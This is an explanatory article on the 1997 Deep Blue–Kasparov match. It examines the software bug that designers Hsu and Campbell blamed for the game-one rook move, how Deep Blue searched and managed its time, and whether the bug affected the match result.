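# The 1997 Deep Blue–Kasparov match and the software bug said to have influenced it

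## The match, the people and the two disputed moments

Deep Blue was a chess computer that IBM built in the 1990s to play the world champion. In May 1997, it beat Garry Kasparov 3½–2½ in a six-game match in New York, making him the first reigning champion to lose a match to a computer under tournament conditions. In 2012, one of the machine's designers, Murray Campbell, said in an interview for Nate Silver's book *The Signal and the Noise* that a software bug had made Deep Blue play a random move in game one. According to Boyd (2015), Silver argued that Kasparov took the odd move for a sign of superior intelligence, and that it badly shook his confidence. Many later retellings put the bug in game two. Kasparov has denied, through an aide, that the move affected him at all.

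### Kasparov and the Deep Blue team

Kasparov won the world title in 1985, at 22, younger than any champion before him (O'Neill, 2017, *We don't need to lose out to machines, says the man who did*), and he still held it twelve years later. His rating before the match was 2820, his highest up to then, according to *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, an eyewitness report by two computer scientists, Schaeffer and Plaat. A chess rating is a number computed from a player's results, adjusted for the strength of the opponents. According to *Mind over Machine* (Hoekenga, 2007), the median American tournament player is rated about 1200, and a player rated 200 points above another wins about three times in four. The 1997 match did not put Kasparov's title at risk (Chabris, *Brave New Chess World*), but it was the first match he had ever lost.

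Deep Blue grew out of student work at Carnegie Mellon University. According to *Deep Blue*, IBM's own history of the project, the graduate student Feng-hsiung Hsu helped develop a chess machine called ChipTest in 1985. Campbell, a computer scientist and good chess player, began working with him around that time. Their next machine, Deep Thought, became the first to beat a grandmaster (a holder of the highest title in chess) in tournament play in 1988. IBM hired both men in 1989, and Kasparov easily won a two-game match against Deep Thought that year. The programmer Joe Hoane joined in late 1990. Horgan, in *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move*, lists C. J. Tan as the team's manager and Jerry Brody as another programmer.

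Kasparov first played Deep Blue in a six-game match in Philadelphia in February 1996. The machine won the opening game, the first that a reigning world champion had lost to a computer under tournament conditions. The score was 2–2 after four games, and Kasparov won the last two to take the match 4–2.

The team responded mostly by working on the machine's chess knowledge. In *Deep Blue*, the designers' technical account, Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) write that they considered the machine's searching ability acceptable and spent most of the time between the matches on the part that judges positions. Joel Benjamin, an American grandmaster who had beaten a small version of the machine 2–0 before the Philadelphia match, helped with this and worked on the project full-time from August 1996. Little of this was public. Schaeffer and Plaat report that most experts expected Kasparov to score at least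 four points out of six again. Kasparov himself prepared for an opponent much like the commercial programs of the day.

### The conditions and the results

The rematch ran from May 3 to May 11, 1997, at the Equitable Center in Manhattan. The players met on the 35th floor, in a television set made to look like a professor's study. A member of the IBM team sat opposite Kasparov, typed his moves into a terminal and made the machine's replies on the board. The computer was in a locked room down the hall. Up to 500 spectators, most of whom had paid $25, watched on screens in an auditorium at the bottom of the building. IBM put up $1.1 million in prize money, $700,000 for the winner and $400,000 for the loser.

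*A Blast from the past* (Yergin, 2005), a message to a computer chess forum, reproduces the match rules. Each side had two hours for its first 40 moves, one hour for the next 20, and 30 minutes for the rest of the game. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, appointed the arbiter, who had to be acceptable to both IBM and Kasparov. An ACM appeals board watched the playing hall and heard disputes.

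Several of the rules bear on the later disputes. IBM's operator could offer a draw, accept one or resign without consulting the machine. If Deep Blue had a technical fault, the operator could talk to anyone he chose, provided it was not Kasparov's turn to move. Under the same condition, IBM could replace any or all of the hardware and software during a game, and no rule limited what the team could change between games. A forum reply to Hyatt, in *Did a bug in Deep Blue lead to Kasparov's defeat?*, quotes a passage from Hsu's memoir in which Hoane repairs the bug on the night after game one, so Deep Blue played game two with a slightly different program.

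The rules did not let the IBM team take any part in choosing moves. In the dispute, "human intervention" means a person choosing or changing the machine's move during a game.

In *IBM OWES MANKIND A REMATCH*, an essay for *Time* that May, Kasparov complained that IBM had been "at once a player, organizer, arbitrator and sponsor". The word "arbitrator" overstates IBM's role, given who appointed the arbiter. Schaeffer and Plaat grant him the narrower point that IBM was paying all the impartial people involved, but they observe that this had not bothered him in 1996, when he won.

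| Game | Date | White | Black | Result | Moves | Score, Kasparov–Deep Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 3 | Kasparov | Deep Blue | Kasparov won | 45 | 1–0 |
| 2 | May 4 | Deep Blue | Kasparov | Deep Blue won | 45 | 1–1 |
| 3 | May 6 | Kasparov | Deep Blue | Draw | 48 | 1½–1½ |
| 4 | May 7 | Deep Blue | Kasparov | Draw | 56 | 2–2 |
| 5 | May 10 | Kasparov | Deep Blue | Draw | 49 | 2½–2½ |
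| 6 | May 11 | Deep Blue | Kasparov | Deep Blue won | 19 | 2½–3½ |

A win counts one point and a draw half a point for each side. Deep Blue won games two and six. In game two it slowly outplayed Kasparov over a whole afternoon. Game six ended in less than an hour, after Kasparov made a known opening mistake on his seventh move. "I lost my fighting spirit," he said that day, according to *IBM Chess Machine Beats Humanity's Champ* (Weber, 1997). The three draws in between were also lively. Schaeffer and Plaat thought that Kasparov had played the better chess over the match but had failed to turn his chances into wins.

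### Reading the moves

Chess players record a game as a list of moves. Each square has a name, such as e4, made up of a letter for its column (a to h from White's left) and a number for its row (1 to 8 from White's side). A capital letter stands for the piece that moves: K for king, Q for queen, R for rook, B for bishop and N for knight. A move without a capital is a pawn move. An "x" marks a capture and a "+" marks a check, which is an attack on the enemy king.

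Each numbered move covers a turn by White and a turn by Black. In 37.Be4, White's 37th move, a bishop moves to e4. Three dots after the number mark a move by Black, so in 44...Rd1, Black's 44th move, a rook moves to d1. In 36.axb5, a white pawn on the a-file (the column lettered a) captures on b5.

Strong players seldom wait for checkmate. They resign, or concede the game, once they consider the position hopeless. That judgment can be wrong. For example, a losing player may still be able to draw by perpetual check, an endless series of checks that the opponent cannot escape.

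A chess engine is a program that searches through possible continuations and scores the positions they lead to. The score, called the evaluation, is usually counted in pawns and is positive when White stands better, so +1 means an advantage worth about one extra pawn for White. In the opening, a program can skip the search and play from an opening book, a store of moves prepared in advance. Benjamin and three other grandmasters compiled Deep Blue's book of about 4,000 positions by hand. A book move reflects their preparation, so an opponent can't use it to judge how well the machine calculates.

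### The rook move and the bishop move

In game one Kasparov had given up a rook for a bishop and gained two dangerous pawns. By move 44 they stood side by side on f6 and g6, two squares from the far edge of the board, where a pawn becomes a queen. Deep Blue, playing Black, moved a rook from d5 to d1 (44...Rd1, the "game-one rook move"). Kasparov pushed a pawn to g7, and the IBM team resigned.

Campbell described the bug to Foo (2014) in *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue*, a piece for American public radio. He said Deep Blue had been calculating a move that would hold out as long as possible, but a bug made it switch at the last second to a very bad one. Deep Blue was going to lose in the long run anyway, he said, so on his account the bug only hastened the defeat.

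The other disputed moment came the next day, when Deep Blue was playing White and already pressing. Kasparov's pieces had little room. On move 36 Deep Blue could have moved its queen to b6 to go after Black's pawns, and according to the game notes in ChessBase's *The Man vs. The Machine documentary*, most programs went straight for the material. Deep Blue instead exchanged a pair of pawns with 36.axb5 and then put its bishop on e4. Black's one hope of active play was to advance the pawn on e5 and open a path for the bishop behind it, but the white bishop on e4 blocked that pawn. Kasparov resigned eight moves later.

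The two disputed moments are the pawn capture and the bishop move in game two. Kasparov found it hard to believe that a machine had chosen them, and after game three he publicly suggested that strong human players might have been helping Deep Blue. IBM denied this.

Within a day of game two, people analysing it on the internet concluded that Kasparov had resigned a position he could have drawn by perpetual check. His team waited to tell him until lunch, after a glass of wine. Schaeffer and Plaat write that he thought for five minutes before agreeing.

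The bug and the suspicion of human help concern different moves in different games. Deep Blue's designers attribute the rook move, a blunder made when the machine was losing, to a bug. The bishop move came in game two, when Deep Blue was winning, and led to the accusation of human help because it seemed too good. Journalists have nonetheless confused the two. In a September 2012 article for *Wired*, Finley described the refined game-two move that had sent Kasparov "into a tizzy" and reported that a designer now blamed it on a bug.

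The mix-up changes the argument, because a bug that produced the bishop move would have directly helped Deep Blue win a game. The rook move gained Deep Blue nothing on the board, so a bug that produced it could have helped only through its psychological effect on Kasparov.

### Four links

The claim that a bug cost Kasparov the match is really a chain of four claims:

1. A bug produced a move, 44...Rd1.
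2. Kasparov misread that move as a sign of great depth.
3. The misreading changed the way he played afterwards.
4. The changed play changed the result of the match.

Each claim needs a different kind of evidence. Evidence of a bug can come from engineers and the machine's records. Evidence of what Kasparov thought on the evening of May 3 has to come from him and the people who were with him. Whether he then played differently has to be judged from the moves of the later games. The last claim is hypothetical, since it concerns how the match would have gone if the rook move had been an ordinary one.

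The whole chain is also less likely to be true than any single claim in it. If each of the four claims had an 80% chance of being true, given that the earlier ones were true, the chance that all four were true would be about 41% (0.8⁴).

Campbell is sure of the bug but much less sure of its effect on Kasparov. His theory, he told Foo, is that Kasparov overestimated the machine and so never looked for the draw in game two, because he assumed it would not make a mistake that allowed one. Campbell added that he did not know whether this was true. Mig Greengard, Kasparov's aide, said in the same programme that Kasparov called the idea ridiculous. But Greengard agreed that Kasparov had lost his bearings, which he blamed on the strong play in game two, and agreed about why he missed the draw. This makes the bug story hard to test, because Kasparov could have overrated Deep Blue, and suffered for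 it, without dwelling on the rook move.

A draw in game two would have been enough for Kasparov to tie the match 3–3, if every other game had gone as it did. But he would have started game three in a different state of mind after holding that position, and there is no good reason to suppose that the remaining four games would have gone the same way.

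## How Deep Blue chose a move

The first claim in the chain, that a bug produced the rook move, is hard to judge without knowing how Deep Blue normally chose a move. Its designers explained this in three technical papers. *Deep Blue System Overview* (Hsu, Campbell and Hoane, 1995) describes the machine before it was finished. *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (Hsu, 1999) covers the custom chips, and a paper by Campbell and colleagues covers the finished system.

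In outline, Deep Blue answered each of Kasparov's moves by first looking up the new position in its opening book. If the position was not there, the program searched for about three minutes, looking a few moves ahead at first and then further, and keeping track of the best move so far. When the time was up, it played that move.

### Moves from stored games

Deep Blue's opening book was small, but the team had checked every position in it with overnight searches. Before each game, they chose one of several sets of openings based on the state of the match. They kept last-minute corrections in a separate "override" book. None of the lines they had prepared specifically for Kasparov came up.

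After the opening book ran out, a second system, the extended book, used a database of 700,000 games to steer Deep Blue towards moves that grandmasters had played. It gave each move a bonus or penalty based on how often, how recently and how successfully strong players had played it. Deep Blue would play a move with a 10-point bonus, for example, unless the search scored another move more than 10 points higher. The bonus could reach half a pawn. If one move's bonus was far larger than the others, Deep Blue could play that move without searching.

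### Looking ahead

A ply is one move by one player, so a search of 12 plies covers six moves by each side. A chess engine cannot follow every line to the end of the game, so it stops at some depth, scores the positions it has reached and works backwards from them. Where White is to move, it takes the highest score, and where Black is to move, it takes the lowest, on the assumption that each side will choose its best move. Programmers call this procedure minimax.

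Suppose, to take an invented example, that White can play move A or move B, and that Black has two sensible replies to each.

| Line | Evaluation at 10 plies | Evaluation at 11 plies |
|---|---|---|
| A, then Black's first reply | +0.8 | +0.8 |
| A, then Black's second reply | +1.5 | +0.4 |
| Value of A (the lower of the two) | +0.8 | +0.4 |
| B, then Black's first reply | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| B, then Black's second reply | +0.9 | +0.9 |
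| Value of B (the lower of the two) | +0.7 | +0.7 |

At 10 plies, Black's best reply to A leaves White at +0.8 and the best reply to B leaves White at +0.7, so the engine ranks A above B. The principal variation is the sequence of best moves the engine has found for both sides, starting with A.

A chess engine can save a lot of work by dropping bad moves early. If one reply to a move wins the queen, the engine does not need to examine the other replies. This shortcut, called alpha-beta, lets a program search roughly twice as deep as plain minimax if it tends to examine the best moves first. Even with this shortcut, Deep Blue examined close to 40 billion positions per move, according to Hsu.

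Deep Blue searched the position to a shallow depth, then one ply deeper, and so on, in passes called iterations. An extra ply requires about six times the search speed on average, according to Hsu and colleagues, so most of the thinking time goes into the last iteration or two. Searching this way gives the program a usable move almost from the start.

### Processors and chips

Deep Blue was an IBM RS/6000 SP, a computer with 30 general-purpose processors linked by a fast switch. Each processor controlled 16 chess chips, which Hsu had designed only to search and score chess positions.

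Deep Blue divided its search among three layers. In a 12-ply search, one processor, the master, searched the first four plies, multiplying the number of positions by about a thousand. All 30 processors then searched the next four plies, multiplying the number by about another thousand, and the chips searched the last four. The processors handled about two thirds of the depth but less than 1% of the positions. They ran ordinary software, which the team could change at will. The chips were very fast, but their search method was fixed in silicon.

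| Quantity | 1997 machine |
|---|---|
| General-purpose processors | 30 |
| Chess chips | 480 |
| Speed of one chip | 2 to 2.5 million positions per second |
| Theoretical top speed of the system | about 1 billion positions per second |
| Average speed in the match (searches over one minute) | 126 million positions per second |
| Highest sustained speed in the match | 330 million positions per second |
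| Average depth of a three-minute search, without extensions | 12.2 plies |
| Depth along forcing lines | up to about 40 plies |

Hsu put Deep Blue's sustained speed at 200 million positions per second. According to Campbell and colleagues, that speed was typical in quiet positions but fell to about 100 million in sharp ones. Much of the effort was wasted because a chess search is hard to divide among many processors. The designers estimated the full system's efficiency at 8% to 12%, which would make its 480 chips equivalent to roughly 40 to 60 perfectly coordinated ones.

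There is little doubt that the 1997 machine had 480 chess chips. It had 30 processors with 16 chips each, and both Hsu and Campbell and colleagues give that total. The 1995 paper gives 512 as the theoretical maximum for a 16-processor computer, but the designers added that they had no plan to build such a system. The Institute (2021), a publication of the engineering society IEEE, credited the final machine with more than 500 processors and 216 chess chips. The first figure is right if it includes the chips (480 plus 30 makes 510), but 216 is the number of chips in the machine that lost in 1996.

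Accounts of how deep Deep Blue searched also differ. Its logs give depths in the form 9(6), which the chess programmer Robert Hyatt takes to mean nine plies in software and six more on the chips, or 15 in all. The designers' description suggests a lower total. They write that iteration 12 had a minimum of eight plies in software, which leaves four for the chips, and they calculated their average of 12.2 plies from the iterations reached in the match. If the first number in the log is the iteration, 9(6) means a basic depth of nine plies.

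### Searching some lines much deeper

Deep Blue searched some lines far deeper than others, which makes the basic depth less important. Strong human players also search selectively, and may calculate one forced sequence for 20 moves while barely glancing at the alternatives. The designers wanted the same selectivity, but they also wanted to guarantee that the machine would search every line to some minimum depth. They estimated that the extra searching reduced the basic depth by about two plies.

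The software tracked credit separately for each side. When a player had only one good move or had to respond to a serious threat, the software added credit for that line, in steps as small as a quarter of a ply. Once a side had built up two plies of credit, the program used some of it to search that line further. A single forced reply therefore changed little, but a series of them could make the search much deeper. Without such limits, the extensions would have multiplied and the search would never have finished.

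The designers measured search depth on the position before the game-two bishop move, using Deep Blue Jr., a smaller version of the machine. At iteration 12, the software alone searched some lines as deep as 23 plies. The designers estimated that the chips' part of the search brought the maximum to between 29 and 39 plies.

At the end of a line of moves, the chips also kept searching through captures and certain checks until the position was calm enough to score. This is called quiescence search. Counting the pieces in the middle of an exchange would be misleading, for example when one side has captured a queen and the other is about to recapture.

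### Scoring a position

A chip scored a position by adding up values for the patterns it recognised. Some patterns were simple, such as a knight on a particular square, and others combined many facts about pawns, open lines and king safety. In interviews for the Computer History Museum, Campbell put the number of patterns at about 8,000 (*Oral History of Murray Campbell*, 2006), while Hsu spoke of about 3,000 terms (*Oral History of Feng-Hsiung Hsu*, 2005). They were probably counting different things, since Hsu was describing the terms as the team had written them in software and Campbell was describing the patterns built into the hardware.

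One pattern came from Joel Benjamin, the team's grandmaster. Beginners learn to put their rooks on an open file, one with no pawns in the way. Benjamin pointed out that it is sometimes better to put a rook behind a pawn that can capture and open the file later, when the player chooses. The designers gave such a rook about half the value it would have on an open file, and they later called the feature critically important in game two.

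The team could not add patterns after the chips were made, but it could change the weight given to each one. The program also adjusted many of these weights before every search to suit the position on the board, and loaded them onto the chips. It did not repeat the full adjustment during the search, so some weights could be wrong for positions much further ahead, for example after an exchange of queens.

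Bad weights could produce odd play without any fault in the program's logic. Shortly before the match, the team raised the weights for king safety so far that the scores hit a ceiling. Hsu said that beyond that point the machine could not distinguish a very bad king position from an extremely bad one, and he connected this with some strange-looking play around the kings in game one. Such play is therefore poor evidence that a program has crashed or lost track of its search.

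### Running out of time

Before each search, the program set two time targets. The normal target was roughly the time left until the next time control divided by the number of moves still to make, less a reserve for technical problems. The panic target was about a third of the remaining time. With an hour left for 20 moves, the normal target would be a little under three minutes and the panic target about 20 minutes.

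When it reached its normal time target, the program usually stopped searching and played its current best move. It kept searching if that move's score had dropped by 15 points or more since the previous iteration, if the score seemed about to drop, or if a new move seemed about to overtake it. The designers called this extra time panic time. The program often entered panic time during a game, but it used all of it only once in the match.

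The last column of the invented example shows such a drop. One ply deeper, the engine finds a strong continuation for Black after the second reply to A, and White's score there falls from +1.5 to +0.4. Black would now choose that reply, so A is worth only +0.4. Programmers say a move has "failed low" when a deeper search scores it worse than expected.

If A fails low just as the normal time runs out, the program goes into panic time and looks for something better. If it finds that B is still worth +0.7, it can stop at once and play B, because B is within 15 points of A's earlier score of +0.8, assuming that a point is a hundredth of a pawn, the usual unit. If B were worth only +0.5, the program would keep searching until it finished the iteration or reached the panic target.

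Anyone watching the screen would have seen A as the preferred move for nearly three minutes, and then B played on the board. The program was meant to work this way. Late switches were to be expected, because the last iteration took so much of the time that new information about the preferred move often arrived near the end. Campbell told the Computer History Museum that Deep Blue might look eight moves ahead within two seconds and then spend the last two minutes on one additional step.

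Hyatt notes that when two moves are close in value, the choice between them depends mainly on when the search stops. The same position could even produce different moves on different runs, because Deep Blue's processors did not finish their jobs in exactly the same order each time and small differences in timing could affect the result. A late switch is therefore weak evidence of a bug. A switch to a move that the program's own search had scored as clearly worse would be much more suspicious.

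### From the program to the board

A human operator made Deep Blue's moves on the board. A photograph on the Chessprogramming wiki's page *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997* shows Hsu with Kasparov just after Kasparov resigned game two, which suggests that Hsu was the operator that day.

Campbell explained that the team left decisions about draws to the operator because a program that evaluates its position as better will decline every draw, even in endings that grandmasters have long known to be drawn, such as rook and two pawns against rook and one pawn on the same side of the board. Deep Blue might have made Kasparov play on needlessly for hours.

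### Where a fault could enter

The designers did not try to catalogue the ways Deep Blue could go wrong, so this account is mostly inferred from the design. An unintended move could come from a wrong score during the search or from a mistake in reading out the final choice, and these would have quite different effects.

Deep Blue could give a line of play a wrong score if it treated the result of an interrupted search as complete. It interrupted searches routinely. If a chip had examined more than 8,000 positions without finishing, the software stopped it and did more of the work itself. A processor could also return an unfinished job to the master, which would divide it up again.

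A result could also go missing between processors. They sent their results to the master rather than to one another, and the master had to gather them before it could finish an iteration. If one failed to arrive, the master might compare the moves without a vital refutation. Such a bug would be hard to find because the timing varied, so the error might not recur when the engineers reran the position. Campbell and colleagues acknowledge that this made debugging much more difficult. They also write that they left the code for dividing up the search largely unchanged after the 1996 match, during which programming errors had crashed the machine.

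Wrong scores do surprisingly little harm to a chess program's play. Campbell told the Computer History Museum that one could find "the most horrendous errors you can imagine in the code" and the machine would still seem to do something reasonable. He attributed this to the amount of searching. Even if one term in the evaluation shifts the score in the wrong direction, the program still counts the pieces and weighs the other features it evaluates.

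The structure of the search also limits the effect of errors. Most engines store the scores of positions they have already examined, and occasionally they confuse two positions and retrieve the wrong score. According to *A Tricky Position For Chess Programs*, such errors usually disappear within a few levels of the search, because a side chooses another move if the wrong score makes a position look bad for it, and the opponent avoids the position if the score makes it look too good. The article also cites Hyatt and another programmer, Anthony Cozzie, who found that even frequent mix-ups usually had little effect on playing strength.

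This protection works only while there are still alternatives to compare. It would not help if the search worked properly but the program then reported the wrong move, because no later step would correct it. The risk would be greatest at the time limit, when the program had to stop hundreds of searches and report its best move, possibly just after that move had failed low and before the program had settled on a replacement. A single chip search could establish only whether a position was better or worse than a given score, so the program might have established that its preferred move had become worse, but not yet by how much. A mistake in handling that situation could make the program output a move that the search had never favoured.

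A programmer might provide a fallback move for the program to play when its normal method fails to choose one. The designers describe no such fallback in any of the three papers, nor any random choice of move. The closest thing they describe is a rule that the program plays its current best move when time runs out. Because Deep Blue deepened its search one step at a time, it should nearly always have had a sensible move from the previous iteration, so a separate emergency rule would rarely have been needed. Still, the papers are overviews of a very large system, and the designers could easily have left out a few lines of emergency code.

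The bug story does not depend on Deep Blue having a rule for choosing moves at random. In a forum discussion, Hyatt at first called the story nonsense, asking who would program a chess engine to do that. Another member answered that a bug could make the choice random in effect. Hyatt accepted that there had been a bug after a third member quoted Hsu's memoir, in which Hsu traces the fault to the way the program handled time control.

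## The engineers' account of the bug in game one

The evidence for a bug is the testimony of two of Deep Blue's designers, Hsu and Campbell, and the position in which they say it occurred. The position shows how much the rook move could still hurt Deep Blue's chances.

### How Kasparov reached a winning position

Kasparov began game one quietly and built up a small advantage. According to Schaeffer and Plaat, Deep Blue then suddenly opened up the position, and the commentators started to worry about Kasparov. But he had everything under control. On move 30 he pushed a pawn to f4, attacking a black bishop, and let Deep Blue take his rook on e2 in return for the bishop. Giving up a rook for a bishop or knight is called an exchange sacrifice.

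Beginners learn to count a pawn as one point, a bishop or knight as three and a rook as five. On that scale Kasparov lost two points in the trade, but he also gained a pawn. His main compensation was two pawns on f5 and g6, close to the black king, with no black pawns in front of them. Schaeffer and Plaat describe this as the kind of position that computers were notoriously bad at judging. Fritz, the commercial program that the commentators used to follow the games, gave scores in game one that differed greatly from the grandmasters' opinions and, reportedly, from Deep Blue's own scores.

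The players exchanged queens on moves 34 and 35, and four more pieces came off the board between moves 41 and 43. That left Kasparov with a rook, a bishop and five pawns against Deep Blue's two rooks and four pawns. By the point count taught to beginners, Deep Blue was still ahead, 14 to 13. But 44.f6 put Kasparov's two advanced pawns side by side, backed by his rook and bishop, and Deep Blue had no good way to stop both with its rooks.

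Schaeffer and Plaat report that analysis after the game showed Deep Blue could have drawn once the queens were off the board, though they do not name the drawing move. They joke that the machine needed to search a few more plies. The decisive mistake therefore came somewhere between moves 35 and 43, during what seems to have been ordinary play. Hsu and Campbell blame the bug only for the move that came after that mistake.

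### The check that Deep Blue did not give

The rook move, 44...Rd1, did nothing to stop the pawns, and the IBM team resigned after 45.g7. The pawn on f6 protected the one on g7 from the black king and could advance on the next move to attack Deep Blue's other rook.

The obvious alternative was to move the same rook sideways with 44...Rf5+, giving check. ChessBase reprinted notes on this position that the English grandmaster John Nunn wrote in 1997, together with several lines that begin with the check. Kasparov's king would have had a choice of squares, and the notes mark only 45.Ke3 with an exclamation point, the usual sign for a strong move. The main line then goes like this:

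1. Deep Blue checks again and wins Kasparov's bishop.
2. Kasparov uses the time to push both pawns to the seventh rank, one step from promotion.
3. Deep Blue gives a long series of rook checks, while Kasparov's king walks up the board and one of his pawns becomes a queen.
4. Deep Blue gives up a rook to keep the checks going, which leaves it with one rook against a queen and a rook.

This line runs to Black's 58th move, and 12 of Black's 15 moves in it are checks. Kasparov would have had to be careful. In one side variation, Deep Blue moves a rook to d1 and threatens checkmate on h1. Kasparov would be mated if he made a queen then, so in the notes he promotes his pawn to a knight, which gives check. He could also have gone wrong at the start with the natural-looking 45.Kg3. The line after that move breaks off with Deep Blue threatening mate on h5.

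So Deep Blue was probably lost whatever it played, but the check would have made Kasparov play out the win. The notes list moves without engine scores, so they don't show how far behind Deep Blue was. They do suggest that by moving the rook, Deep Blue gave up roughly 14 more moves of resistance and a few chances for Kasparov to make a mistake. Even that may be an overestimate, since IBM's operator could have resigned at any point.

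Nunn did not criticise the rook move. His only comment on the end of the game was that Kasparov had played it well, both as chess and as psychology. For the check, he referred readers to a separate piece by "Frederic", apparently Frederic Friedel, who had been on Kasparov's team during the match. If so, people close to Kasparov were already analysing the missing check in 1997, years before Hsu named it in print.

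The check is also the move one would expect from a program in Deep Blue's situation. When every line loses, a chess engine chooses the one in which the loss looks smallest or comes latest. Checks help delay the loss because each one forces a reply and uses up two plies of the search. Enough of them can push the loss beyond the end of the search, making the position look better than it is. This behavior supports the designers' claim that Deep Blue had been about to play something other than 44...Rd1.

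### Three statements over twelve years

Hsu gave his account in his 2002 memoir, *Behind Deep Blue*. The forum quotation that corrected Hyatt is better evidence of what the book contains than such quotations, which are usually weak, because Hyatt owned the book and looked up the passage himself. He had also proofread Hsu's manuscript years before.

In *Behind Deep Blue*, a review of the memoir posted on the technology site Slashdot in November 2002, ianb104 described the bug as one of two interesting tidbits about the match and added that the game was already lost. The bug was therefore public knowledge, at least among people who read about computer chess, ten years before Nate Silver's book made it famous.

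Campbell's comments to Silver spread in 2012 through news reports, including Coldewey's *Glitch may have helped supercomputer beat chess champ in historic match* for NBC News and Finley's article in *Wired*. Two years later, Campbell himself told Foo the story on the radio.

| Speaker and year | Years after the game | What happened to the move | What caused it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hsu, 2002 | 5 | Deep Blue intended 44...Rf5+, which would have prolonged the game, but played 44...Rd1 | A bug the team had already met in a training game, related to the handling of time control |
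| Campbell to Silver, 2012, as reported by Coldewey and Finley | 15 | Deep Blue could not select a move and picked one at random | A bug the engineers thought they had fixed |
| Campbell to Foo, 2014 | 17 | Deep Blue was calculating a move that would prolong the game, then switched at the last second to a random one | A bug in the program |

Before the Kasparov match, Deep Blue Jr. played a training match against the American grandmaster Larry Christiansen. In the first game it reached a promising position and then, Hsu writes, "suddenly gave up a pawn for no apparent chess reason." The team traced this to a software bug that had made it play a random move. Hsu says the same bug recurred at the end of game one against Kasparov, and that by then it had "haunted us for over a month."

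Hsu's story is considerably more believable because he describes a fault that had already occurred in another game, on the smaller Deep Blue Jr. If the rook move were the only example, a sceptic could suspect the designers of inventing a bug afterwards to excuse an ugly move. The earlier game also counts against Coldewey's summary, in which the bug appeared when Deep Blue was "cornered", because Deep Blue Jr. was in a good position when it threw away the pawn.

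A bug of this kind is plausible. Another forum member asked Hyatt how many chess programs have no serious bug that appears only once in a hundred or a thousand games. Deep Blue was especially prone to such bugs because the team kept changing its software and the full machine had played very few serious games.

Hsu and Campbell are not independent witnesses, however. They had worked together for more than a decade, and Campbell could have refreshed his memory from Hsu's book, so their agreement in 2014 is weaker evidence than agreement between two strangers would be. Campbell's account still adds some support, because he was also an insider who was there and could have contradicted Hsu, but he gave the same outline.

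### What "random" might mean

According to all three statements, Deep Blue's normal search should not have produced 44...Rd1. The statements differ on how the program came to play it.

In the version that Finley took from Silver's book, the program failed to choose a move and picked one at random as a fallback. In Hsu's version, and in Campbell's radio interview, the program already had a usable move and should not have needed a fallback, but it played a different move.

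The second description is more likely to be right. It comes from Hsu's book and from Campbell speaking for himself, whereas Campbell's 2012 remarks were reported by an author and then by journalists. Foo's programme gets other facts wrong, such as calling the match the best of five games, but the transcript preserves Campbell's words. The description also fits Deep Blue's design, since the machine would almost always have had a move ready from the previous iteration.

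The engineers themselves used the word "random". Hsu used it in 2002 for the move against Christiansen, and Campbell used it on the radio. But neither man says that the program was written to pick a move by lot, and programmers often call a result random when they mean only that it has no sensible connection with what the program was supposed to do. Deep Blue might, for instance, have played a move left over from an earlier search or the first move in a list, and either would have looked random to someone watching.

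The move itself can't settle the question. After 44.f6 Black had 25 legal moves, so a uniformly random choice would have produced 44...Rd1 one time in 25. Several of the other moves would also have lost quickly. One would expect a bad move in a bad position from a random choice, a leftover result or a scrambled list.

Hsu's remark about time control suggests that the bug was in the part of the program that ended the search, which fits Campbell's memory of a switch "at the last second."

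The first time control came at move 40, so the rook move was Deep Blue's fourth in the new period, soon after the program had to start budgeting its time again. A time-control bug could easily show up around such a change, but the timing may be a coincidence. Deep Blue played moves 41 to 43 without any reported trouble, and Hsu does not link the bug to the start of a new period in his remark.

Legitimate late switches were common, so the evidence that this one was a fault is the designers' statement that the program was supposed to play a different move. That does not fit easily with a comment by Joel Benjamin, the team's grandmaster, under the chess writer Albert Silver's article *Deep Blue's cheating move* (2015). Benjamin wrote that the logs show every move Deep Blue played as its principal variation just beforehand. He was defending the team against accusations of cheating in game two,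 and may not have been thinking of the rook move. If he was right about that move too, the bug must have affected what the program recorded as its best line, and not only the final output.

### The repair

Hsu writes that Hoane, working late on the night after game one, "finally fixed the bug". This is compatible with Coldewey's report that the engineers thought they had already fixed it. The team had known about the problem since at least early April and could have tried a repair that failed, as the word "finally" suggests.

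If Hoane's repair before game two worked, the bug that caused the rook move in game one cannot also explain the pawn capture and the bishop move in game two, the moves that most impressed Kasparov.

It is harder to establish whether the repair worked. Programmers usually test a repair by recreating the conditions in which the fault appeared and checking that it does not return. That is difficult with an intermittent fault, especially on a machine whose timing varied, and Hoane had only one night. Still, finding the cause is usually the hard part, and he had two examples to compare, the games against Christiansen and Kasparov. Hsu, writing five years later, treats the bug as fixed.

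Hsu discusses changes the team considered besides the repair, including one to how the program treated files that might open later, the subject of Benjamin's suggestion about rooks. In his comments on Silver's article, Benjamin confirms that the team made some changes between games, but he doesn't think they ever altered the values of the pieces, as Kasparov had speculated they did. The program that played game two may therefore have evaluated positions differently from the one that played game one, as well as lacking the bug, though nothing in these accounts suggests that the team rebuilt it overnight.

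### Other faults in 1996 and 1997

The rook move was one of several malfunctions that Deep Blue's designers have acknowledged. The machine was often barely ready in time. ianb104 notes that the complete Deep Blue had never played a game before it first faced Kasparov in February 1996, only weeks after the team began putting it together. Programming errors crashed the machine during the 1996 match.

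Deep Blue played game two of the 1996 match without its opening book because of a configuration error. The extended book still worked and kept Deep Blue in established opening theory through move 13. Kasparov won in 73 moves. The error was embarrassing but probably did little harm, because the extended book did nearly the same job in the opening and the game lasted another 60 moves.

Campbell described this error in a 1999 article. But in Horgan's interview with the team soon after the match, he had rejected the suggestion that their tinkering between the first two games lost them the match. He said that it had no influence, and that "there were no errors of any consequence in the second game." Hoane added that the only human error was turning down Kasparov's draw offer in game five.

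Campbell's two statements do not strictly contradict each other, since a missing opening book that did no harm might reasonably count as an error of no consequence. But anyone reading the interview in 1996 would have concluded that the machine had worked properly. The designers' early silence about a fault is therefore weak evidence that there was no fault. This was also true in 1997, when they had a competitive reason to keep quiet, because telling Kasparov about the bug during the match would have helped him understand his opponent. Campbell told Silver that Kasparov "didn't come up with the theory" that the move was a bug.

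The new chips for the 1997 machine had a different problem, a design error that made a chip generate "phantom queens", pieces that existed on its internal chessboard but not in the game. Switching off a feature of the chip was one remedy, but it made the chip much slower. For a while Deep Blue's chips ran at about the speed of commercial chess programs, so the team played a match against some of them on equal terms. According to ianb104, the engineers later found a workaround that avoided the slowdown and had it in place before the match with Kasparov. Hsu does not connect the phantom queens with the rook move, which he attributes to software.

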